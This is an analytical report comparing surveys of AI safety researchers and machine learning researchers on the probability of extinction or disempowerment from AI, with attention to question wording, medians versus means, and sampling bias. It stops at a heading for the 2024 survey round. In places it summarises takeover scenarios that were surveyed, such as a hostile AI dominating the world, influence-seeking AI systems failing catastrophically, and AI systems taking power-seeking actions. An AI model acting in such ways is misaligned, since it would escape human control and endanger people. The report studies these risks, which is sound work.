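# Extinction risk estimates of AI safety researchers and of machine learning researchers: comparing the surveys

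## What is being compared, and why the comparison is made

Since 2016, several groups have surveyed researchers about the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or another equally permanent disaster. The surveys cover two populations. AI safety researchers work mainly on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, either through technical research on AI systems or through research on how companies and governments should handle them. Machine learning researchers develop methods for computers to learn from data, and few of them work mainly on catastrophic risk.

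The best-known results for the two groups differ widely. Safety researchers tend to give estimates in the tens of percent. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports median (middle) answers of 20 and 30 percent to two questions put to people working on long-term AI risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports a median of 25 percent among 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, surveyed in February 2026.

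The figure usually cited for machine learning researchers is 5 percent. It comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which sent its Expert Survey on Progress in AI to authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists a median of 5 percent for 2016, and medians of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, for 2022 and 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a median of 10 percent for the December 2024 round. The older rounds remain in use. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which put the survey's question to 241 language models, uses the 2023 round as its human benchmark.

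The headline gap is the ratio between the two groups' best-known median estimates, with no adjustment for question wording, sample or survey date. That ratio is four to six, or two to three using the newest survey round.

### What each side makes of the gap

The argument over such numbers reached a wide public in 2026. In September the Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. Surveys can help show whether such estimates are common among people who understand the technology or limited to a small group. Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) presented a new survey of AI researchers as a sign that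 unease had spread beyond safety campaigners.

People who doubt the high estimates attribute the gap to self-selection. Someone who thinks extinction from AI very unlikely has little reason to spend a career preventing it, so a survey of safety researchers mostly reaches people who were already persuaded of the risk. On this view, the machine learning figure is the better guide to informed opinion, because the safety figure mainly reflects who chose to join the field. One commenter on the 2026 summit survey described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas, give them memos by its central members to read, and then poll them. The organisers disputed how much the memos mattered, but conceded in their write-up that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated work.

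People who take the high estimates seriously read the same gap as a sign that machine learning researchers have paid little attention to the question. A researcher can publish a good paper on image recognition without forming a view on humanity's long-term future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10.3 percent of respondents in the 2023 round said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. On this view, the 5 percent estimate is a quick guess by people who know the technology but have not worked through the arguments, while safety researchers are the specialists on extinction risk.

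Neither objection settles much, partly because the same kinds of objection can be used to support the opposite view. *Expert survey on AI risk* (2024) grants that in 2016 critics could fairly complain that most machine learning researchers had not seriously considered existential risk. Those critics wanted to dismiss the 5 percent estimate as too high, while safety researchers make the same complaint to dismiss it as too low. Some researchers also suspected bias in the framing of the extinction questions, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* in Scientific American, because AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds, part of a philanthropic movement whose backers have supported campaigns on AI risk.

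People disagree about whether 5 percent is reassuring. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, called it "totally bad news" in IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). She argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that many people had assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax, and that the survey removes that reason. But the same 5 percent seems like good news when compared with 25 percent.

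A commenter on Hanania's article argues that the gap hardly matters, because a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction both call for much the same policy of cutting the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That seems right about whether to act at all. It is less convincing about drastic measures such as halting development, where people who give 2 percent and people who give 17 percent could reasonably weigh the lost benefits differently.

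All of these readings take for granted that the two groups answered the same question. Mostly they did not.

### The events in question

The surveys use three terms that news reports often treat as one. *Extinction* is the death of every human, so a disaster that left any survivors would not count. *Disempowerment* is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had.

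A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall because it used AI to watch and police everyone would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Billions of people would go on living, but their descendants would permanently lose nearly everything a free future might have held. This might not count as disempowerment either, as most surveys use the term, since some humans would still be in charge.

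Humanity could also be permanently disempowered without an existential catastrophe. One respondent to the 2026 summit survey put the probability of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that a disempowered humanity might still have a future worth something. So disempowerment and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. Extinction is the narrowest of the three, so a consistent person cannot give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe, and will usually give it a lower one.

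The term "existential catastrophe" is vague. In the discussion under his results, Bensinger said that losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies would clearly qualify. Another participant replied that the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where very little of humanity's potential remains. Two people with the same expectations about the future could therefore report different risks.

The main AI Impacts questions are about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The common shorthand "a 5 percent chance of extinction" leaves out disempowerment. AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction.

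Another AI Impacts question uses a fourth term, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). This is the organisation's name for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition concerns what machines could do, so HLMI could exist while most people still had their jobs. Respondents must assume, even if they doubt it, that HLMI will exist at some time. They then divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as the example of the worst.

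### How to read a survey's numbers

Suppose that nine researchers give the following probabilities of extinction from AI, in percent (the numbers are invented):

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 25, 90

The median is the fifth of the nine answers, 5 percent. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, 144 / 9 = 16 percent. Most of the difference comes from the one person who said 90 percent. If that person had said 30 percent instead, the mean would be about 9 percent and the median would still be 5 percent. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so when most answers are low, any extreme ones are high and pull the mean above the median. The mean is also higher than the median in the real surveys. For extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent in 2023. The 2026 summit survey had a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent.

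| Statistic for the nine invented answers | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Mean | 16% |
| Share who gave at least 5% | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Share who think extinction more likely than not | 1 of 9 (11%) |

The five values are easy to confuse because they are all percentages describing the same answers. The most common mistake is to take a median of 5 percent to mean that 5 percent of researchers expect extinction. The share who expect extinction can change greatly while the median stays the same. If the person who answered 90 percent had answered 30 instead, nobody in the group would expect extinction, and if all four people above the median had answered 90, nearly half the group would. The median would be 5 percent in both cases.

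A median of 5 percent implies that at least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more. TIME's *Katja Grace* correctly reports that in 2023 a majority of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. On the HLMI question, the share was 58 percent. It can exceed half because people like round numbers, and many respondents answered exactly 5 percent.

IFLScience made a related mistake in *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, calling the 5 percent the "mean prediction". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the actual mean on one of the 2023 extinction questions as 16.2 percent. A writer who takes the 5 percent for a mean may compare it with another group's mean, which makes the gap between the groups look wider than it is.

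So far the nine answers represent only the nine people who gave them. To learn about a larger group from their answers, we need to know where those people came from. The *sampling frame* is the list from which a survey draws its respondents, and the *response rate* is the share of the people invited who answer. If 60 people were invited and these nine answered, the response rate is 15 percent, the same as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

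*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. If the views of the other 51 people on the list have the same spread as those of the nine who answered, the median for all 60 is still 5 percent. If all 51 would have said 1 percent, the true median is 1 percent and the survey has overstated it fivefold. A low response rate makes such an error possible but does not show that one occurred. Finding out requires comparing respondents with non-respondents on whatever else is known about them, or checking whether the people with most reason to take part gave unusual answers.

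A high response rate does not correct for a biased list of people to survey. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke and colleagues (2021) got answers from 56 percent of the 135 safety and governance researchers they wrote to, a far higher rate than in any AI Impacts round. Had all 135 replied, the survey would still have measured only the opinion of people at organisations that work on AI risk. In a more extreme case, Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer was near 50 percent, though the question was about unimpeded AI development. That sample clearly does not represent Harvard, let alone AI researchers. The lists behind the better-known surveys differ less obviously, so the effect of the list on the results is harder to see.

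### The steps of a fair comparison

The aim is to replace the headline gap between the two groups' estimates with a *matched gap*, the difference that remains when the questions, samples and dates are as alike as the data allow. The matching has to come before any explanation, because what seems to explain the headline gap may only explain a difference in wording.

1. Collect the surveys of both groups, including the less quoted ones. The usual range of 20 to 30 percent for safety researchers leaves out the survey by Clarke and colleagues, whose median for an existential catastrophe due to AI, as one of its organisers reported under Bensinger's results, was 10 percent.
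2. Match the event. Extinction has to stand beside extinction, and the cause and the period have to agree as well: "from AI" is narrower than "from anything", and "before 2100" is narrower than "ever".
3. Match the form of the answer. That means medians against medians, and it also means watching for differences in how a questionnaire asks for a probability, since people who pick from a menu of options may answer differently from people who write down a number of their own.
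4. Match the samples, by date and by the kind of person who answered. Opinion among machine learning researchers in 2016 is a poor partner for opinion among safety researchers in 2026.
5. Calculate what is left, both in percentage points and as a ratio. Medians of 5 and 25 percent are 20 points apart and differ by a factor of five; medians of 1 and 5 percent differ by the same factor and are only 4 points apart.
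6. Check the result against studies that put one question to both groups at the same time. Such studies are few and small, but they need no adjustment for wording or date.
7. Only then interpret. Self-selection and inattention are both candidate explanations, and how much either of them has to explain depends on the size of the matched gap.

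## Surveys of AI safety researchers

Few surveys have asked AI safety researchers, as a group, how likely a catastrophe is. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys*, last updated in May 2023, lists six surveys of AI experts in general and only two of experts on AI safety or governance, one by Bensinger and one by Clarke and colleagues. A 2008 conference poll, a 2023 staff survey and the 2026 summit survey also give figures. The medians in these five surveys run from 5 to 80 percent, a much wider range than the familiar 20 to 30 percent.

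### Where the 20 and 30 percent come from

Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. He ran his survey from 3 to 26 May 2021, after an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in which he had quoted his own 2017 guess about what safety researchers believe. The survey gave him a way to check that guess.

He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at five organisations passed the survey on to colleagues who did research on long-term AI topics, or had done a lot of it. The five were the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. About 117 people received the survey and 44 (38 percent) answered. The number of recipients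 is approximate because, at OpenAI for example, the representative posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members and estimated how many of them qualified.

Respondents answered two questions about the probability that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because of a particular cause. In the first, which we call the *research question*, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the second, the *misalignment question*, it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Neither question had a time limit.

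The research question is harder to answer than the misalignment question because it compares two possible worlds. In his notes, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of an otherwise identical world that makes a huge effort on technical safety. His example was ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years, well before anyone builds an AI as capable as a human. If the future would go just as badly after all that work, a shortage of research did not cause the bad outcome, so the case does not count under the research question, though it could still count under the misalignment question. Someone who thinks that AI systems will escape control however much research people do should therefore give a low answer to the research question and a high one to the misalignment question.

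*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a median of 20 percent and a mean of about 30 percent for the research question, and a median of 30 percent and a mean of about 40 percent for the misalignment question. Individual answers varied widely. One respondent answered about 2 percent to both questions and put the chance that humans achieve human-level AI at 94 percent. Another answered 98 and 96 percent.

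Many respondents said their numbers were unstable and might change if they thought for longer. Some were also unsure what to count. One respondent answered 50 percent to the misalignment question, counting futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, but would have answered about 15 percent on a narrower reading.

### Differences by employer and type of work

Respondents could name their employer, and 27 of the 44 did, but none named DeepMind. Bensinger gave figures for several groups when he discussed the results with readers.

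| Employer | People | Research question: median / mean | Misalignment question: median / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% / 70% | 70% / 80% |
| Any other named employer | 22 | 10% / 19% | 26% / 28% |
| None named | 17 | not published | 35% / 45% |
| All respondents | 44 | 20% / 30% | 30% / 40% |

The respondents from MIRI were clearly more pessimistic than the rest, but there were only five of them. Without their answers, the mean would fall from 30 to about 25 percent on the research question and from 40 to about 35 percent on the misalignment question. Some of the 17 people who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI. The median on the research question depends more on which respondents are included. It was 10 percent among people who named an employer other than MIRI, compared with the usually quoted 20 percent.

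The survey also asked whether people had done a lot of technical safety research, a lot of governance or strategy research, or both. Bensinger charted the two groups' answers but gave numbers for only one comparison, which covered the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named MIRI, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Of these, 11 gave more than 10 percent on the research question. Ten of those 11 were among the 15 who did technical work, which leaves one of the four who did only strategy work. Technical researchers may worry more about a shortage of technical research, but four people are too few to tell.

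Bensinger checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had been more likely to respond than the other people invited. MIRI staff made up about 15 percent of the people invited and 19 percent of the respondents who named an employer, so the imbalance was small. He advised caution because this check cannot detect non-response bias within each organisation.

### What Bensinger and his readers had predicted

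In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a claim close to the research question. The 11 out of 19 in the survey come to 58 percent. He attributed part of the shortfall to changes in the field since 2017, but accepted that the result cast doubt on his guess.

His readers, by contrast, guessed too low. He had published the questions and the invitation list a few days before the results so that people could register forecasts. On the research question, one reader predicted a median of 6 percent and a mean of 14 percent, and another predicted 10 and 18 percent. A third guessed an average of about 20 percent on both questions. The first reader correctly expected a higher mean at MIRI than elsewhere, but predicted 40 percent for MIRI and 7 percent elsewhere, while the actual means were 70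 and 19 percent.

That reader kept a database of public estimates of existential risk, in which the survey's results ranked about fourth highest among roughly 15 comparable figures. This was odd, because most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. Bensinger suggested that pessimists say less in public because a high number makes a person sound like a crank and might cause a panic. The reader replied that earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower numbers, which a fear of speaking publicly cannot explain. I think this is a good objection, though it leaves the high result unexplained. Bensinger also mentioned that some respondents knew his views and may have shifted their answers towards them.

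### A lower estimate from some of the same organisations

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran one of those anonymous surveys in August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's, and published it in June 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers, some independent and the others at about a dozen organisations working on AI safety or governance, and 75 answered. Four of the organisations were also on Bensinger's list: MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

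Their main aim was to find out which kinds of catastrophe researchers considered most likely. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, and then give a probability to each of these explanations:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, trained by accident to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
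- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to, or worsen, a war between humans.
- Someone misuses AI deliberately.
- Something else happens.

The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "something else" was 20 percent. These figures look like estimates of risk, but they say nothing about how likely a catastrophe is. To get from one to the other we need a second number:

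P(catastrophe through war) = P(war, given a catastrophe) × P(catastrophe)

The scenario figures, however they are combined, cannot be used to work out how likely respondents think an AI catastrophe is, because each figure assumes that a catastrophe happens. Suppose that two researchers both answer 12 percent for war. If one of them puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 50 percent, that person's probability of a catastrophe through war is 6 percent. If the other puts it at 1 percent, the result is 0.12 percent, which is fifty times lower.

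The scenario answers do help in interpreting other surveys. The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The other half covered war, misuse and unnamed possibilities, much of which would fall outside Bensinger's question about misalignment. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds of a fair die). Clarke and colleagues also found that 69 percent of respondents had lowered their probability for the single dominant system since entering the field.

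The questionnaire did ask separately for the overall risk, but the published summary left those answers out. One of the organisers released them elsewhere:

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, if people from the longtermist, effective altruist and rationalist movements did no further work on AI safety and governance | 25% | 32% |

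*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the same medians and adds that individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent. The post misreads the survey when it concludes that most people in the field give a probability of about 10 percent to human extinction from unaligned AI. The question covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, including wars, misuse, and futures in which people survive but achieve far less than they could have. Respondents would presumably have given extinction from unaligned AI less than 10 percent.

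The median was 10 percent for the 2020 survey's broader question and 30 percent for Bensinger's question about misalignment, even though an event that includes misuse and war should be more probable than one limited to misalignment. The organiser who released the figures suggested several causes, including chance, Bensinger's known views and the number of MIRI staff among the respondents. One of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. But MIRI staff cannot account for most of the difference, because the median on the misalignment question was still 26 percent among people who named another employer.

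Bensinger pointed to the invitation lists, since his included OpenAI and DeepMind, while the 2020 list had more small groups and more organisations for which advanced AI was not the main concern. He also thought that the answer options in the 2020 survey might have encouraged low numbers. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The two surveys show that a different list and questionnaire can change the median for safety researchers by a factor of two or three within a year. That is as large as the headline gap between safety researchers and machine learning researchers when the newest AI Impacts round is used.

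### The 2026 summit survey

The most recent figure comes from a February 2026 survey of people due to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. The organisers asked them, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?"

The 59 published answers have a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34.1 percent, and the middle half lies between 14 and 50 percent. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people gave 70 percent or more, with a maximum of 95 percent. The lowest answer, 5 percent, is also the figure usually quoted as the median for machine learning researchers.

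The 59 respondents are those who agreed to let the organisers share their answers. The write-up does not give the number who refused or the number invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate.

The question does not mention AI, and one respondent expected most of the danger to come from the wider effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also defined disempowerment differently. One did not count futures in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today were gone. Another excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shared many of our values.

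Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing humans from seizing power with the help of AI, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. If a dictatorship run by humans does not count as disempowerment, the 25 percent figure leaves out a danger that most respondents thought the field was neglecting.

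Disagreement about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive explains little of the spread in risk estimates. The organisers also asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. The expected date therefore accounts for roughly 6 percent (the correlation squared) of the variation in the risk estimates. Most of the disagreement must be about something else, such as how hard advanced AI will be to control.

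### The lowest and highest medians

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the oldest of the surveys and has the lowest median. It reports an informal poll at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, in which participants gave their best guesses about various disasters before 2100. The median was 5 percent for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19 percent for extinction from any cause.

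The poll also asked about smaller disasters. The median probability that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people was 5 percent, the same as for extinction. For nuclear war, the median fell from 10 percent for a billion deaths to 1 percent for extinction. Participants seem to have expected survivors after a nuclear war but none after an AI disaster on that scale.

The report does not give the number of respondents. It leaves out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero, in which case the medians are too high. The participants were mainly academics who studied catastrophes of many kinds, so few would count as AI safety researchers today. I would treat the result as background to the later surveys, because it is not good evidence about current opinion in the field.

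The highest medians come from Conjecture (2023), an AI safety start-up in London that surveyed its own employees in April 2023. It received 23 responses from people across its teams, with 22 usable answers to each risk question. Both questions used AI Impacts' wording about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 70 percent (mean 59) for the risk from human inability to control advanced AI, and 80 percent (mean 71) for the risk from AI in any form, including deliberate misuse. No one gave less than 10 percent. Unusually, a few low answers pulled the means below the medians.

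The questions specified no time frame, but Maris Sala, who ran the survey, suspected her colleagues had roughly this century in mind. She also noted that respondents had factored in safety work by Conjecture and others, and that their estimates would probably have been higher without it.

A commenter on the version that Conjecture posted to the forum LessWrong argued that the results are very weak evidence about the actual risk. The company's founder, Connor Leahy, put the chance of disaster at around 90 percent, as the commenter recalled, and had set up the company on the assumption that little time was left. People who join such a company probably share its founder's outlook, so its staff would give high numbers whether or not the danger was real. The commenter would have found the same numbers from Facebook's AI staff much more persuasive. This objection seems right, and it applies less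 strongly to the other surveys in this section. It is also a reason not to average Conjecture's figures with the others, since that would treat all the surveys as equally good samples of the field.

### How many people answered

The largest survey of safety researchers found for this report, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), gives no probability of extinction. It covers about 125 people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research, recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response.

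Respondents answered questions about the field by rating their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. They generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, and about two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. These answers are consistent with a high estimate of the risk, but they cannot be converted into an estimate, because a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent could reasonably hold both views.

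That leaves the surveys in this table.

| Survey | Date of answers | Invited | Answers | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | July 2008 | Not stated | Not stated | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% | Not stated |
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | 135 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| *Existential risk from AI survey results*, research question | May 2021 | About 117 | 44 | Drastic loss of future value from too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
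| The same survey, misalignment question | May 2021 | About 117 | 44 | Drastic loss of future value because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Conjecture, loss of control | April 2023 | Not stated | 22 | Extinction or severe disempowerment because humans cannot control AI | 70% | 59% |
| Conjecture, any AI cause | April 2023 | Not stated | 22 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, misuse included | 80% | 71% |
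| 2026 summit survey | February 2026 | Not stated | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Excluding the 2008 poll, the surveys collected about 200 responses (75, 44, 23 and 59). These probably came from fewer than 200 people, since the 2020 and 2021 surveys went to four of the same organisations and some researchers may have answered both. Only 82 of the responses date from 2023 or later, and 23 of those come from one company. The usual range of 20 to 30 percent is based on 103 responses, from Bensinger's survey and the 2026 summit. Other surveys may exist that were unpublished or little noticed, but unless they are much larger, the opinion of AI safety researchers as a group is known only from small samples.

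## Surveys of machine learning researchers

Most of the evidence on machine learning researchers comes from one series of surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. That is more than 5,000 sets of answers, compared with about 200 from safety researchers, although some people probably took part in more than one year. Individual questions can have far fewer answers. In 2022, 149 of the 738 respondents answered the most general question about extinction.

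### Who received the survey

In 2022, AI Impacts invited recent authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which is the main reason the number of respondents almost quadrupled. It invited more than 20,000 people in 2023, and 15 percent of those contacted took the survey.

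People who publish at these venues are active researchers but not necessarily senior ones. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had spent a median of five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare the rounds directly on most topics. It is disputed whether the respondents are typical of AI researchers.

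### The four questions that mention extinction

The HLMI question is the oldest of the four and the only one that was in the 2016 survey. The worst of its five outcomes is labeled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so respondents decide for themselves what else is bad enough to count.

The other three ask for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the period:

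- The *general question* gives the cause as "future AI advances" and has no time limit. AI Impacts introduced it in 2022.
- The *control question*, also from 2022, gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The *100-year question*, added in 2023, repeats the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" at the end.

The general question is the broadest of the three because it covers disasters caused by AI advances at any time, whether or not they result from people's inability to control advanced AI. A consistent respondent would therefore never give a higher probability for the control question or the 100-year question than for the general one. AI Impacts uses this logic in its FAQ, where it counts a 5 percent chance within 100 years as at least 5 percent overall.

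### Why so few people seem to have answered

No respondent saw all four questions. In 2023, everyone who finished the survey received the HLMI question and one of the other three, chosen at random. The numbers of answers suggest that about half the respondents received the general question and about a quarter received each of the others:

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Share of the 2,778 respondents |
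|---|---|---|
| HLMI question | 2,704 | 97% |
| General question | 1,321 | 48% |
| Control question | 661 | 24% |
| 100-year question | 655 | 24% |

Assigning questions at random shortens a survey for each respondent. The 2022 survey already did this because, according to *2022 ai expert survey results*, it had too many questions for any one person to answer in a reasonable time. Random assignment also lets researchers measure the effect of wording. People randomly assigned to two versions of a question should hold much the same views on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the wording.

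Because of this design, most of the researchers who didn't answer the 100-year question never saw it. The question received 655 answers, though the survey had 2,778 respondents, and critics wrongly took such low numbers to mean that most people had skipped the subject, perhaps because they found it silly, leaving mainly the worried to supply the estimates. The three versions of the question together received 2,637 answers, 95 percent of the number of respondents, and even more people answered the HLMI question. AI Impacts also explains in its FAQ that everyone who completed the survey was asked about something like extinction in two different ways.

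Fewer people answered these questions in 2022. The general and control questions together received 311 answers from 738 respondents, and 559 people answered the HLMI question. The 2022 medians for the two direct questions therefore come from about 150 people each, which is more than took part in any of the safety-community surveys but far fewer than the 738 who responded that year.

### Results from 2016 to 2023

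In 2016, the median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the other medians as 20 percent for extremely good, 25 for good on balance, 20 for neutral and 10 for bad on balance. The five medians add up to 80 percent, although each respondent was asked to divide 100 percent among the outcomes.

The five medians add up to less than 100 percent because each comes from a separate ranking of the answers and is unaffected by how high the top answers are, so much of the probability that people put on their favoured outcome is not counted. The medians together therefore do not describe a typical researcher's opinion, and a 5 percent median for the worst outcome does not mean that the group as a whole puts 95 percent on better outcomes.

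The median on the HLMI question was again 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. Answers to the direct questions changed little. The mean went from 15.7 to 16.2 percent on the general question and from 20.5 to 19.4 percent on the control question, while the medians stayed at 5 and 10 percent. The HLMI results alone would suggest that researchers became more optimistic during the year ChatGPT became famous, but if they had become much less worried about extinction, their answers to the direct questions should also have fallen.

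The 100-year question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent in 2023. The mean was slightly lower than for the general question, as one would expect from adding a time limit.

The answers to the control question are more puzzling, because they were higher than those to the general question in both years even though the control question covers fewer disasters. In 2023, the means differed by 3.2 percentage points. With samples of this size, the standard error of that difference (roughly, how much it would vary by chance from one survey to the next) is about 1.2 points, so chance differences between the randomly assigned groups are an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a loss of control seems to have made people give higher numbers.

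Medians can exaggerate differences in opinion. The median for the control question was double the median for the general question, but the mean was only about a fifth higher. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

### How widely the answers vary

In 2023, the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) was 19 points for the general question and 29 points for the control question. Since no answer can be below zero, at least a quarter of respondents must have given 19 percent or more on the general question and 29 percent or more on the control question. A large minority of machine learning researchers therefore gives estimates similar to the medians of 20 to 30 percent among safety researchers.

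Between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the risk at 10 percent or more. Grace and colleagues word this correctly in their abstract, but at one point they describe these respondents as having answered *more* than 10 percent. That cannot be correct, because if 51.4 percent had answered above 10, the median for that version would also have been above 10, and no version had a median that high.

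It is harder to tell what respondents counted as an extremely bad outcome. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the probability on extremely bad outcomes may be for extinction or severe disempowerment, because the medians for the HLMI question and the direct questions are close. The means make this doubtful. The mean was 9 percent for extremely bad outcomes and 16.2 percent for extinction or disempowerment on the general question, but it should not be higher for extinction or disempowerment if these are only some of the extremely bad outcomes. Either the questions led people to think about the risk differently, or some respondents did not regard severe disempowerment as extremely bad. The first explanation seems more likely, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm it.

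Whether a researcher is optimistic or pessimistic about AI overall is a poor indicator of their estimate of extinction risk. In 2023, 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 58.6 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

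### What respondents thought of the arguments

Answers to some of the other questions help explain how a researcher could give extinction a 5 or 10 percent chance and still carry on with ordinary work. In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed respondents a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. This is a version of the alignment problem that many safety researchers work on. About 54 percent of respondents called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

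Grace and colleagues also asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, such as finding unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. Power-seeking is a step in a common argument for extinction risk, so someone who thinks AI systems will probably not seek power has a good reason to give a low estimate of extinction from loss of control, though misuse by people could still cause a disaster.

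Of 671 respondents to another question, 55 percent said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Despite the apparent tension, this can be consistent with a majority giving at least a 5 percent chance to something like extinction. The wording did not specify whose concerns or which risks were meant, and a researcher can think that the public worries about the wrong things while personally worrying about others.

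### The round of December 2024

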